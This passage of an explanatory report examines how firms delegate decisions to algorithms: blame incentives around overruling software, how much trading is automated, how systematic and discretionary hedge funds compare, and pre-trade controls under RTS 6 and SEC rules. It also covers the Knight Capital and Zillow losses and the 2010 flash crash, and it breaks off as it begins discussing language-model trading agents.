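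Refusing to delegate was usually a mistake. Against a rival that had delegated, a firm earned 120 per round on average if it delegated too and 95 if it didn't. Against a rival that hadn't, it earned 57 if it delegated and 50 if it didn't. People chose for themselves whether to delegate, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

Participants also had good reason to be cautious, because once they had delegated, they could not stop the algorithm even while a rival was exploiting it. A real firm could suspend its pricing software after a few bad days. The result is therefore better evidence against delegating to an algorithm that can't be stopped than against delegating in general.

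Recommendations were more popular than full delegation, but two firms that both accepted recommendations earned little more than half as much as two that delegated fully. Customers paid less when the firms accepted recommendations.

### Blame for following or ignoring an algorithm

A manager may care less about whether an order is right than about what happens to her if it is wrong. Suppose the software's orders are wrong 10% of the time and hers 15%. If she loses €100 of her bonus for any wrong order, she does better to follow the software. But if a wrong order costs her €200 when she followed the software and €100 when she used her own judgment, she loses an average of €20 per order by following the software and €15 by deciding herself. She will then overrule the software, although it makes fewer mistakes.

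The same calculation can make her follow software that she knows is more likely to be wrong than she is. Suppose that in the week of the street fair the software has a 60% chance of ordering badly and she has a 20% chance. If she loses €100 for her own mistakes but only €25 for the software's, because she can use it as an excuse, her expected loss is €15 if she follows it and €20 if she corrects it. She then follows the software to avoid blame, and the firm is more likely to get a bad order.

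Dietvorst and his co-authors cite 2013 research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. This gives professionals a reason to avoid algorithms even when they expect the advice to help. They can probably also share the blame for a bad forecast with a human adviser more easily than they can shift it to software.

Researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin found that people who departed from an AI's advice were punished even when the outcome was better, according to The HR Director's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*. Managers paid them lower bonuses, and fear of this led employees to set aside their own expertise, according to a press release on ResponseSource.

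The two findings may differ because of who chose the algorithm. A professional who chooses to consult one may look unsure of herself, while an employee who ignores one her employer installed may look disobedient. If so, a manager would be reluctant to propose software and equally reluctant to overrule it once head office had bought it. Neither study tested this explanation, and a firm would need to compare both penalties among the same staff to know which is stronger.

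People also blame others for results that nobody controlled. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) reports an experiment in which an agent chose between a lottery and a safe asset for another person. That person received the proceeds and then divided some money between the agent and a third party. Recipients blamed agents for the lottery's result whichever option the agents had chosen, so an agent who picked the safe asset could receive less money because the lottery happened to win. A manager who sensibly accepts the software's order faces the same risk if an unusual week makes the alternative look better afterwards.

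An override may expose the person who holds it to more blame. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes research in which people blamed the human more when there was a manual mode, even when the AI was at fault. The right to step in makes people more willing to use an algorithm, but it also gives others a reason to ask why they didn't step in, apart from any legal liability.

### Protecting one's own job

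Evidence that managers refuse algorithms to protect their jobs is mostly indirect. Dietvorst and his co-authors noticed that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own. They suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. Logg found the same difference, with figures of 88% and 66%. But her participants also rated their own forecasts as more accurate than another person's, and none of them had a job at stake, so overconfidence explains the difference at least as well as fear of being replaced.

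In the meta-analysis, people in countries with low unemployment were more favourable to AI. Lu's explanation is that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. But these countries differ from others in many ways, and most participants weren't deciding whether to automate their own work.

A manager who wants to protect her job might say that the software doesn't understand her shop, and so might a manager with good private information. A firm could test for self-protection by guaranteeing some managers, chosen at random, that accepting the software's orders would not affect their pay or position. If those managers then accepted more orders, at least some of the earlier refusals had more to do with protecting their jobs than with what their shops needed.

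## Which trading decisions are automated

Algorithms accounted for 57% of the value of shares traded on the National Stock Exchange of India between April and June 2026, according to the exchange's *Market Pulse* (2026). Nobody approves most of those orders one by one, so trading is a partial exception to managers' reluctance to give up decisions. It is only partial because a firm can let software choose the timing and price of each order while people still decide which companies to buy and how much money to risk.

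### The stages of a trade

The table divides trading into six stages. The last, market making, is a separate business in which a firm offers to buy and sell all day so that other traders have someone to trade with.

| Stage | What the software receives | What it can decide | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Past prices, company accounts, news | Which patterns to report | Which ideas the firm uses |
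| Signal | Current data | Which assets to buy or sell | The rule behind the signal, or the choice itself |
| Position size | The signal, current holdings, how much the price swings | How much of each asset to hold | How much risk the fund may take |
| Capital allocated | The returns and risks of each strategy | Sometimes the split between strategies | The total, and whether a strategy continues |
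| Execution | An order, a deadline, live prices | The time, size and price of each small order | The original order and its limits |
| Market making | Live prices, the firm's own holdings | The prices at which to buy and sell | Which assets to trade, and the largest holding |

Position size is different from capital. A firm might give a strategy £200 million in capital, and the strategy's software might then put £6 million of it into a position in one company.

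### An order for one million shares

Suppose a fund manager decides that a company is undervalued and wants to buy a million of its shares, about a tenth of a normal day's trading. Sellers are offering 20,000 shares at the current price of 500p and another 20,000 at each penny above it. If she bought everything at once, she would have to buy at 50 different prices, from 500p to 549p. She would pay 524.5p on average, which would cost her fund £245,000 more than buying every share at 500p.

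She gives the order to an execution algorithm instead. She sets it to finish by the close of trading, pay no more than 510p a share and account for no more than 15% of the shares traded. The software schedules its purchases using records of how trading normally spreads over the day. If a fifth of trading normally happens in the first hour, it schedules 200,000 shares for that hour.

The software then splits the million shares into about 1,000 small orders. For each order, it decides whether to pay the lowest price on offer or to post a slightly lower bid and wait for a seller. Waiting often saves a penny a share, but the price may rise in the meantime. If good news raises the price by 8p at midday, when the software has bought only half the shares, the other half costs £40,000 more. If the software pays 502p on average, the fund spends £20,000 more than it would have at the original price,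 but much less than if it had bought all the shares at once.

A thousand orders over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day is one every 31 seconds. The manager could approve them all if she did nothing else, but she would add little, since she has no view on whether 11:42 is a better time to buy than 11:43. The software works under level 4 control, action inside limits, so it stops if the price passes 510p, and she must then decide whether the company is still worth buying.

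### A pension fund, a systematic fund and a market maker

A pension fund may automate only the execution of its trades. Its trustees decide to keep, say, 60% of its money in shares, and managers pick the companies. Without the execution software, the fund would own nearly the same shares and would have paid a little more for them. *Why AI hasn't taken over the financial markets. Yet*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, makes the same distinction using its author's own purchases. He decides to buy a share, and his broker's software buys it.

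A systematic fund also automates the choice of what to buy. In *Man vs. Machine*, Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) define systematic managers as those who use rules that a computer carries out with little or no daily human intervention, while discretionary managers rely on human skill for day-to-day decisions. One simple rule is to buy a share index when it is above its average for the past year and sell when it falls below.

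The software can also set the size of the position. Suppose the target is for the fund to gain or lose about £1 million on the index on a typical day. If the index usually moves by 1% a day, the fund holds £100 million of it. If the index starts to move by 2% a day, the software sells £50 million of shares, even though its forecast hasn't changed, and no manager approves the sale. People chose the rule and the target, and they can retire the strategy if they stop believing in it.

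A high-frequency market maker has to automate even more, because it changes its prices many times a second. Suppose it offers to buy 2,000 shares at 499p and to sell 2,000 at 501p. If traders accept both offers, it earns £40. But if bad news cuts the share's value to 495p before the market maker changes its prices, a faster trader can sell it 2,000 shares at 499p, and it loses £80. A firm that trades 500 companies' shares may have to change its prices for all of them at once when the whole market falls.

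A person taking one second to approve each change would need more than eight minutes, and by then other traders would have accepted the worst of the old offers. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025) similarly reports that no human can match a computer's response time in the last minutes before Indian derivatives expire. People at such a firm decide which shares it trades and how many it may hold, but they can't take part in individual decisions.

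### What a share of trading volume measures

Volume is the most common measure of how much trading is automated, because exchanges can count algorithmic orders. NSE's figures cover shares and equity derivatives, which are contracts, such as futures and options, whose value depends on shares or share indices. The Indian financial year starts in April.

| Share of turnover from algorithms | 2014–15 | 2019–20 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | April–June 2026 |
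|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 39% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Equity derivatives | 50% | 59% | 70% | 66% | 66% |

By the exchange's own figures, algorithms' share of equity trading rose by less than half between 2014–15 and 2026, and their share of derivatives trading has fallen since 2024–25. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* describes faster growth, a fourfold rise in a decade. Moneycontrol puts the algorithmic share at BSE, India's other main exchange, at around 40%.

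The result also depends on how the exchange values a trade. The derivatives figures use notional value, the value of the shares or index behind each contract. If NSE instead counts the price that buyers pay for options, the algorithmic share of options trading is 60%.

These percentages don't show how often software chose the investment. The manager who bought a million shares picked the company herself, but her whole purchase counts as algorithmic because she used an execution algorithm. Conversely, if a fund's model picks a share and a trader types in the order by hand, the trade may count as human.

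Volume also gives the most weight to whoever trades most often. Suppose a pension fund buys a million shares and keeps them for ten years, while a market maker buys a million shares of the same company every day and sells them all by the evening. Over those ten years, or 2,500 trading days, the market maker trades five billion shares, counting both purchases and sales. That is 5,000 times as many as the pension fund, although the market maker never owns any overnight.

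The Indian data show a milder version of this. In the first half of 2026, firms trading with their own money made up 34% of share turnover at NSE, and domestic institutions such as mutual funds and insurers made up less than 14%. Yet those institutions bought 4.7 trillion rupees (about $50 billion) more in Indian shares than they sold, so they changed who owned Indian companies far more than their share of turnover suggests. Much of the algorithmic trading seems to be of the fast kind. From April to June, 43% of share turnover came through computers that traders keep inside the exchange's data centre to save time. If all of that was algorithmic, it made up three-quarters of algorithmic turnover.

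Older figures show a wider gap. Hedge funds that use quantitative models accounted for 27% of US share trades in 2016, double their share in 2013, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street still needs human traders*. The World Economic Forum article put such funds' assets at $932 billion a few years later, or 1.3% of the world's investable shares. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different places and years, but no plausible correction would bring them close together.

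The article also claims that people oversee the remaining 98.7%, which overstates their role. That remainder includes index funds. Axios cites a J.P. Morgan analysis in which index-type and quantitative funds together owned 60% of equity assets. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, and nobody at the fund decides that one company is a better investment than another. But people chose the index, and investors chose the fund, so whether the selection counts as automated depends on which of these choices a researcher means.

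### How systematic and discretionary funds have performed

If software chose investments much less well than people, funds would have a reason to automate only the execution of trades. Harvey and his co-authors tested whether it does, using data on more than 9,000 hedge funds between 1996 and 2014. They looked at equity funds, which mainly trade company shares, and macro funds, which trade across markets such as currencies, bonds and share indices. They included funds that had closed, because a sample of only surviving funds would look too successful, and removed returns from before a fund joined the database.

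The database didn't sort equity funds by whether people or algorithms made the decisions, so the researchers searched each fund's description for words such as "algorithm", "computer", "model" and "system". They classed funds with any of these words as systematic and the rest as discretionary. This method is crude because a fund whose manager picks shares by hand with the help of a "valuation model" would count as systematic. Such mistakes would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

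Returns alone are a poor test of skill, because a fund can earn a good return just by holding shares while the market rises. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each group's return came from well-known sources of risk, using the equation

R = α + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + ε.

R is the group's return above the short-term interest rate. Each F is the return on a simple strategy already known in 1996, such as holding government bonds or buying shares that have recently gone up, and each β measures how closely the group followed that strategy. α, or alpha, is the average return that these strategies don't explain. The error term, ε, averages zero. All returns are after fees.

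| Average per year | Return | Alpha | Volatility of the unexplained return | Alpha divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.01% | 4.85% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Discretionary macro | 2.86% | 1.57% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.88% | 1.11% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.09% | 1.22% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds had about three times the alpha of discretionary ones, but their returns were twice as volatile. An investor could have matched the discretionary funds' volatility by putting a little under half her money into systematic funds and keeping the rest in cash. Her alpha would then have been about 2.3%, not much higher than the discretionary funds' 1.57%. The difference in alpha between systematic and discretionary funds was not statistically significant for either macro or equity funds.

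The high alpha of systematic macro funds depends heavily on one adjustment. These funds tended to do well when markets swung sharply, as certain options do. Such options lose money on average because investors pay for the protection, so the researchers credited the funds with 3.2 percentage points a year for providing something similar. This credit offset nearly all of the roughly 3.4 points of return that the other risk factors together explained. The high alpha therefore matters less to an investor who doesn't need the protection.

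Alphas varied much more within each group than between groups. In each group, a fund at the 75th percentile had an alpha at least 5.9 percentage points higher than a fund at the 25th. An investor choosing a fund would have learned little from knowing whether a computer made the decisions.

All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, so they had an interest in the result. But they concluded only that systematic funds did about as well as discretionary ones after adjusting for risk, and that people are probably better at exploiting some market inefficiencies. Their data end in 2014, before much of the recent progress in machine learning. They expected the distinction between systematic and discretionary funds to blur as discretionary managers adopted systematic methods.

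### Do investors avoid systematic funds?

Harvey and colleagues report that some of the world's largest investors in hedge funds avoid systematic funds partly or entirely. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed 26% of the money, so the average systematic fund was about a fifth smaller than the average discretionary one.

This is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Systematic funds may have been younger, or may have turned money away because their strategies work only on a small scale. The young adults in Germann and Merkle's experiment showed no aversion to an investment algorithm.

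The investors had also given reasons, some of which can be tested. The results of systematic funds varied about as much as those of discretionary funds, although investors had said that systematic funds are all alike. Systematic funds also didn't do worse, although investors had said they must because they use only data from the past. Investors also complained that the funds are hard to understand, and data on returns can't settle that complaint. A trustee who has to explain a loss to pensioners may reasonably prefer a manager who can tell her why he bought the shares.

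### Why trading was easy to delegate

Trading has the features that make warehouse work easy to automate, and it is also a race against rivals. An acquisition, in which one company buys another, has almost none of these features.

Funds can find out quickly how well a program executes trades. A fund that places 100 large orders a week can send half of them, chosen at random, through a new program and compare the prices it gets within a month or two. A manufacturer that buys a rival for £2 billion may wait five years to find out whether the two businesses work well together. Even then it won't know how it would have done without the deal, and it can't repeat the purchase to check.

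The objective is also easy to write down. An execution algorithm has to buy a given number of shares as cheaply as possible by a deadline, and the fund can measure its success in pence per share. The value of an acquisition, by contrast, depends on whether good engineers stay, how competitors respond and what else the company could have done with the money. Most boardroom disagreement is about how much each of these is worth.

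Single orders are small. In the example, each was for about 1,000 shares, or £5,000, so paying a penny too much per share wasted £10. A buyer that overpays by 10% for a £2 billion company loses £200 million in one decision and can't easily undo it. But small orders protect a firm only if the mistakes are unrelated. If a fault affects every order, the losses can add up to a very large sum, so trading firms set limits on the total.

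Speed also matters more in market making than in acquisitions. A market maker that waits for approval loses money to rivals that don't. An acquisition takes months of negotiation and legal work, so cutting a second or a day from the board's decision would rarely make a difference.

A shop's weekly stock order meets all of these conditions except speed, yet managers in many firms still insist on changing such orders. Firms did automate card payments and online advertising, which have to be fast. This suggests that firms often automate a decision because a person would be too slow to make it. Speed can't be the only reason, though, because the pension fund gave its order to software even though the order could have taken all week. Presumably software was cheaper and nobody cared about making the decision themselves.

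### Where the argument fails in finance

These conditions describe execution and market making much better than they describe choosing investments. Feedback on a whole strategy can be slow. A strategy as good as the average of the systematic macro funds, with alpha equal to 0.44 times its volatility, needs about 21 years of returns before their average is two standard errors above zero, a common test for ruling out luck. Few investors would wait that long, and the strategy might stop working first.

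Researchers can try to save time by testing ideas on old prices, but a worthless rule can look profitable by luck. If they test 200 worthless rules and each has a 5% chance of looking profitable, about ten will. To tell whether a rule's success was luck, they need data they didn't use to find it.

Old data can also mislead even when a trading rule has some value. Bond prices rose over most of 1996 to 2014, and holding bonds added about two percentage points a year to the return of systematic macro funds. A rule fitted to those years that bought bonds would have had good results for nearly two decades, but those results would be weak evidence of how it would perform when interest rates were rising.

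Other traders change the market as well. Axios describes trading programs converging on the same strategies, after which returns fall. Suppose a model detects that a certain share tends to rise by 2p after a particular kind of news, and trading costs 0.5p a share. One fund that buys on the news makes 1.5p a share. If ten funds buy on the same news, the price jumps before most of them have finished buying, and the profit disappears. A test on data from before the other funds adopted the strategy will still show a profit of 1.5p a share.

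Even execution software can go wrong on an unusual day. The algorithm buying a million shares was set to buy 200,000 in the first hour because two million normally change hands then. If only 400,000 do, it would have to make half of all purchases to stay on schedule, which would push up the price it pays. The manager's 15% cap prevents this, but it also limits the software to 60,000 shares in that hour, so it may not finish the order by the close.

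People don't necessarily do better than algorithms when a market changes. Isaac Newton doubled his money on South Sea Company shares in 1720, sold them, bought back at a much higher price and lost £20,000, according to the World Economic Forum article. But people may learn about a change before it shows up in the data. When a revision of India's tax on securities transactions raised trading costs, the share of index futures turnover from computers in NSE's data centre fell from 42.7% to 39.3%, and the exchange thinks the tax may be part of the reason. A rule that earned a fraction of a rupee per trade under the old tax might lose money under the new one. The rule's results would show this only after it had lost money, but anyone at the firm who had read about the new tax could have changed the rule before the tax took effect.

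## Limits, kill switches and large losses

A trading rule that stops working usually loses money gradually, but a software fault can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone finds the cause. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Regulators let firms send orders without a person approving each one, as long as the firms limit what the software can do. Knight had several limits, but none could stop the faulty orders.

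### Controls on a system that acts alone

The European Union's main rules for firms that use algorithmic trading are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Britain kept them after leaving the EU.

Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must test it away from live trading, check that it works with the exchange's systems, and make sure it will keep working when markets are under stress. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. Software that only picks investments is exempt from the testing rules if people place the resulting orders by hand.

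The firm then sets limits, and software checks each order against them before it leaves the firm. The table shows possible settings for a program that buys 1,000 shares at a time at about 500p each.

| Control | Possible setting | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the current price | An order to buy at 600p |
| Maximum order value | £50,000 | An order for 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 |
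| Message limit | 50 a second | A flood of orders and cancellations |
| Repeat limit | 1,000 executions | A program stuck in a loop |
| Position limit | £2 million | A large holding built from small orders |
| Loss limit | £50,000 a day | A strategy that keeps losing money |

RTS 6 names the first four. It also requires limits on positions and on market risk, but leaves firms to choose the figures.

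Limits on single orders are not enough. Suppose a fault makes the program buy 1,000 shares ten times a second. Each order is worth £5,000 and has a normal price, so it passes the first two checks. After 40 seconds the program reaches the £2 million position limit and stops. If the firm then sells the shares for 1% less than it paid, it loses £20,000. Without the position and repeat limits, the program could buy £180 million of shares in an hour.

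While the program trades, the trader in charge of it and an independent risk team must monitor it, and their screens must show an alert within five seconds of a problem. The faulty program would have sent 50 orders by then, so monitoring can't replace automatic limits. Staff can send an order that a limit has blocked only if the risk team checks it and a designated person authorises it, and the exception can cover only that trade.

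The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a single decision must be enough to do this. But cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If the program has already bought £2 million of shares, the firm still owns them and can lose money on them.

The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, is less specific about methods. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block duplicate orders, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole firm. The firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

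Recent European revisions have changed these controls little. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* (2025), in force since 23 October 2025, altered only some wording about the annual self-assessment in Britain's version of RTS 6. In the EU, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors on pre-trade controls, testing, outsourcing and the use of AI in trading. The briefing isn't binding and supplements the existing rules. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces the briefing to a review of firms' pre-trade controls that followed a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022.

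### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment against RTS 6, along with the validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings about areas that needed a closer look.

The firms' self-assessments had improved since the previous review, in February 2018, and most firms understood the rules better. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on internal servers so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms released algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades. Many scrutinized an existing algorithm as closely as a new one before using it in a new market, even if it had worked elsewhere for years.

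Testing and accountability were weaker. Some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's tests. Some had not made clear who was responsible for which control. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as those on outsourced IT.

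The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the FCA used attestations (formal confirmations) to make sure two of the firms made progress.

The review is good evidence of how firms document and organise their controls, but weaker evidence of whether those controls would work in an emergency, because the FCA relied largely on the firms' own documents and did not report testing the limits itself. Knight had also assessed its own controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied with the US rule. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal that an important one was missing.

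### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS system received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It did the same job as the execution software that bought a million shares for the fund manager.

The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated the old code, it would keep trading after it had filled the order.

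In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code from all eight SMARS servers when it installed the new code, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to do so.

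Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. If a customer wanted 100 shares, this server could buy 100, fail to register that it had finished, and keep buying. In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million transactions, or about 1,500 a second. The transactions covered more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. These totals include orders that Power Peg later processed on the other servers.

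Several controls should have stopped it. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. It limited order prices to within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders like these, which had arrived before the opening. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. Some strategies elsewhere in the firm did shut down automatically when they lost too much.

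Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then processed orders on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

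By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the positions' value, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. A working limit might have needed to be higher to let normal trading continue, but even a $100 million limit would have implied a loss of about $7 million.

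Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The trading loss had almost bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013).

According to the order, Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to set live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

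Knight's customers had chosen what to trade and the algorithm only had to carry out their orders, so better judgment by the software would not have prevented the loss. A lack of people watching was not the problem either. On paper, SMARS acted within limits (level 4), but no limit could stop it that day, so its control was closer to level 5.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Market prices can also fall sharply when a firm's controls work as intended. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, traced the fall to many traders and their programs reacting to one another.

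The report begins with a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

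This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm aims to sell about 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, it aims to sell 4,500, even though no more investors want to buy and keep them. The algorithm was following its instructions, but volume had become a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. A price limit like the 510p one in the fund manager's order would have stopped it.

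The futures fell about 3% in four minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

Many individual shares were still falling. As prices moved sharply, automated trading systems paused and some firms withdrew from the market. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many did it at once, sellers had almost nobody to trade with. Some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% higher or lower than shortly before.

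The causes of the crash remain disputed. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market and said that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. But the withdrawals show that kill switches can leave other traders worse off while protecting the firm that uses them.

A firm's own tests may not reveal this weakness. Some of the firms in the FCA's review tested algorithms on prices from past periods of stress. These tests can show how an algorithm reacts to a falling market, but not how other firms' algorithms would have reacted to its orders. Exchanges can address the problem in a way a single firm can't, by halting trading for everyone at once.

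### Zillow's home-buying business

The property website Zillow had a problem that a kill switch could only partly solve. From 2018 it bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. To set its offers, it had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on its (2021) earnings call that the company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each house. Instead, it made almost 6% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. A trading firm can discover within seconds that it has paid too much for a share, but Zillow could be sure only when a house sold, and by then it had bought many more.

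Zillow stopped making new purchases in October 2021. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the value of the houses it owned by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, more than 40% of the combined loss, mainly on houses it would buy in the fourth quarter. Zillow had already contracted to buy most of these by the end of September.

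Zillow expected to need until mid-2022 to sell most of its houses. By early December, a month after announcing the closure, it had sold more than half of those it planned to resell, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Makes Progress As It Exits Home-Flipping* (2021).

People as well as an algorithm set the offers that led to Zillow's half-billion-dollar loss. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises a complaint by investors, who say that Zillow at first based its offers on an algorithm and the views of specialist pricing analysts. By their account, Zillow then fell behind its competitors and began Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7%. They say purchases more than doubled in a single quarter.

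These are allegations, and a trial is not due until September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court declined on 5 October 2026 to review a ruling that let the investors sue as a group, but that decision does not settle who set the prices.

If the allegations are true, the managers' increases could have caused much of Zillow's losses. Suppose the algorithm offered $400,000 for a house, a price at which Zillow would have broken even. If managers added 7%, Zillow would lose $28,000, compared with the $8,000 it was prepared to lose.

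Zillow blamed its forecasts. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the call that the company had decided to buy houses faster while its forecasts were not keeping up with rising prices. Price growth then slowed, and the company was left with houses it had agreed to buy for more than it could resell them for. Both this and the investors' account could be true, because managers might have raised the offers to make up for forecasts that were too low. The evidence doesn't show how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the higher offers.

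Even forecasts that are right on average can lead to overpaying. Suppose Zillow offers $380,000 for one house and $420,000 for another, and each is worth $400,000. The average offer is correct, but the owner of the second house is more likely to accept. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so this effect could have been large, but the company did not say how large it was.

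### The cost of a rare failure

Suppose automating a decision earns a firm $10 million a year but causes a $460 million loss once in 50 years. The loss averages $9.2 million a year, which leaves a gain of $0.8 million. If a limit caps the loss at $20 million, the average falls to $0.4 million a year and the gain rises to $9.6 million.

The limit is therefore worth $8.8 million a year before running costs. If it stopped the software unnecessarily 20 times a year, at $100,000 each time, the stops would cost $2 million, and the firm would still be much better off with the limit than without it. Having a person approve every order might also prevent the large loss, but the firm would give up most of the $10 million because the business depends on speed.

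Nobody can know that such a failure happens once in 50 years. If the true rate is once in 25 years, the average cost without a limit is $18.4 million a year, and automation loses money. A firm can't tell the two rates apart quickly. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of ten years without a failure is 82% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. With the $20 million cap, the firm doesn't need to know which rate is right, because the average cost is below $1 million a year in both cases.

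The average also understates the cost of a loss that would bankrupt the firm. Suppose the firm has $400 million in capital and other business worth $600 million in future profits. A $20 million loss would leave the other business intact, but a $460 million loss would close the firm and cost its owners the full $1 billion. The larger loss then costs an average of $20 million a year, twice what automation earns.

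Good years also can't make up for a bad year that the firm doesn't survive. If its risk of failure is 2% each year, it has an 18% chance of failing within ten years and a 64% chance within 50. An investor with small stakes in many such firms can spread this risk, but the firm's staff and managers can't. Lenders should worry too, because they may have to absorb the last $60 million of the loss.

A cap on losses works only if the firm can sell before the price falls much further. Houses sell slowly, so the firm has to limit how much it buys. If prices could fall by 10% before it sold, a $20 million cap on losses would allow it to own $200 million of houses, or 500 at $400,000 each. Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 a month. If each took four months to resell, it would own 20,000 houses worth $8 billion, and a 10% fall would cost $800 million, a quarter of its $3.2 billion in cash and investments.

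Zillow could have bought fewer houses, but Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only if it were much larger. When the company put its recent forecasting errors into its model of that larger business, the model showed a high likelihood of "putting the whole company at risk" at some point.

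## Language-model agents that trade or run a business

Price and position limits work well on software that can only buy and sell. An AI agent can do much more, and investment firms have been cautious with agents so far, letting them propose trading strategies but seldom letting them trade. But several retail brokers already let customers' agents buy and sell by themselves. In public tests with real money, agents have lost money more often than they have made it, although a small shop run by one agent eventually became profitable.

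### Instructions in words

The execution algorithm that bought a million shares needed only a quantity, a deadline, a maximum price and a cap on its share of trading. An agent takes its instructions in ordinary sentences because it relies on a language model, software that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. A customer can tell an agent to buy energy shares as oil prices rise, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times in 2026. The agent then has to decide which companies to buy, how big a rise in oil matters, how much to spend and when to sell. One agent might put £500 into a fund of energy companies and another £10,000 into a single oil driller, and both would have followed the instruction.

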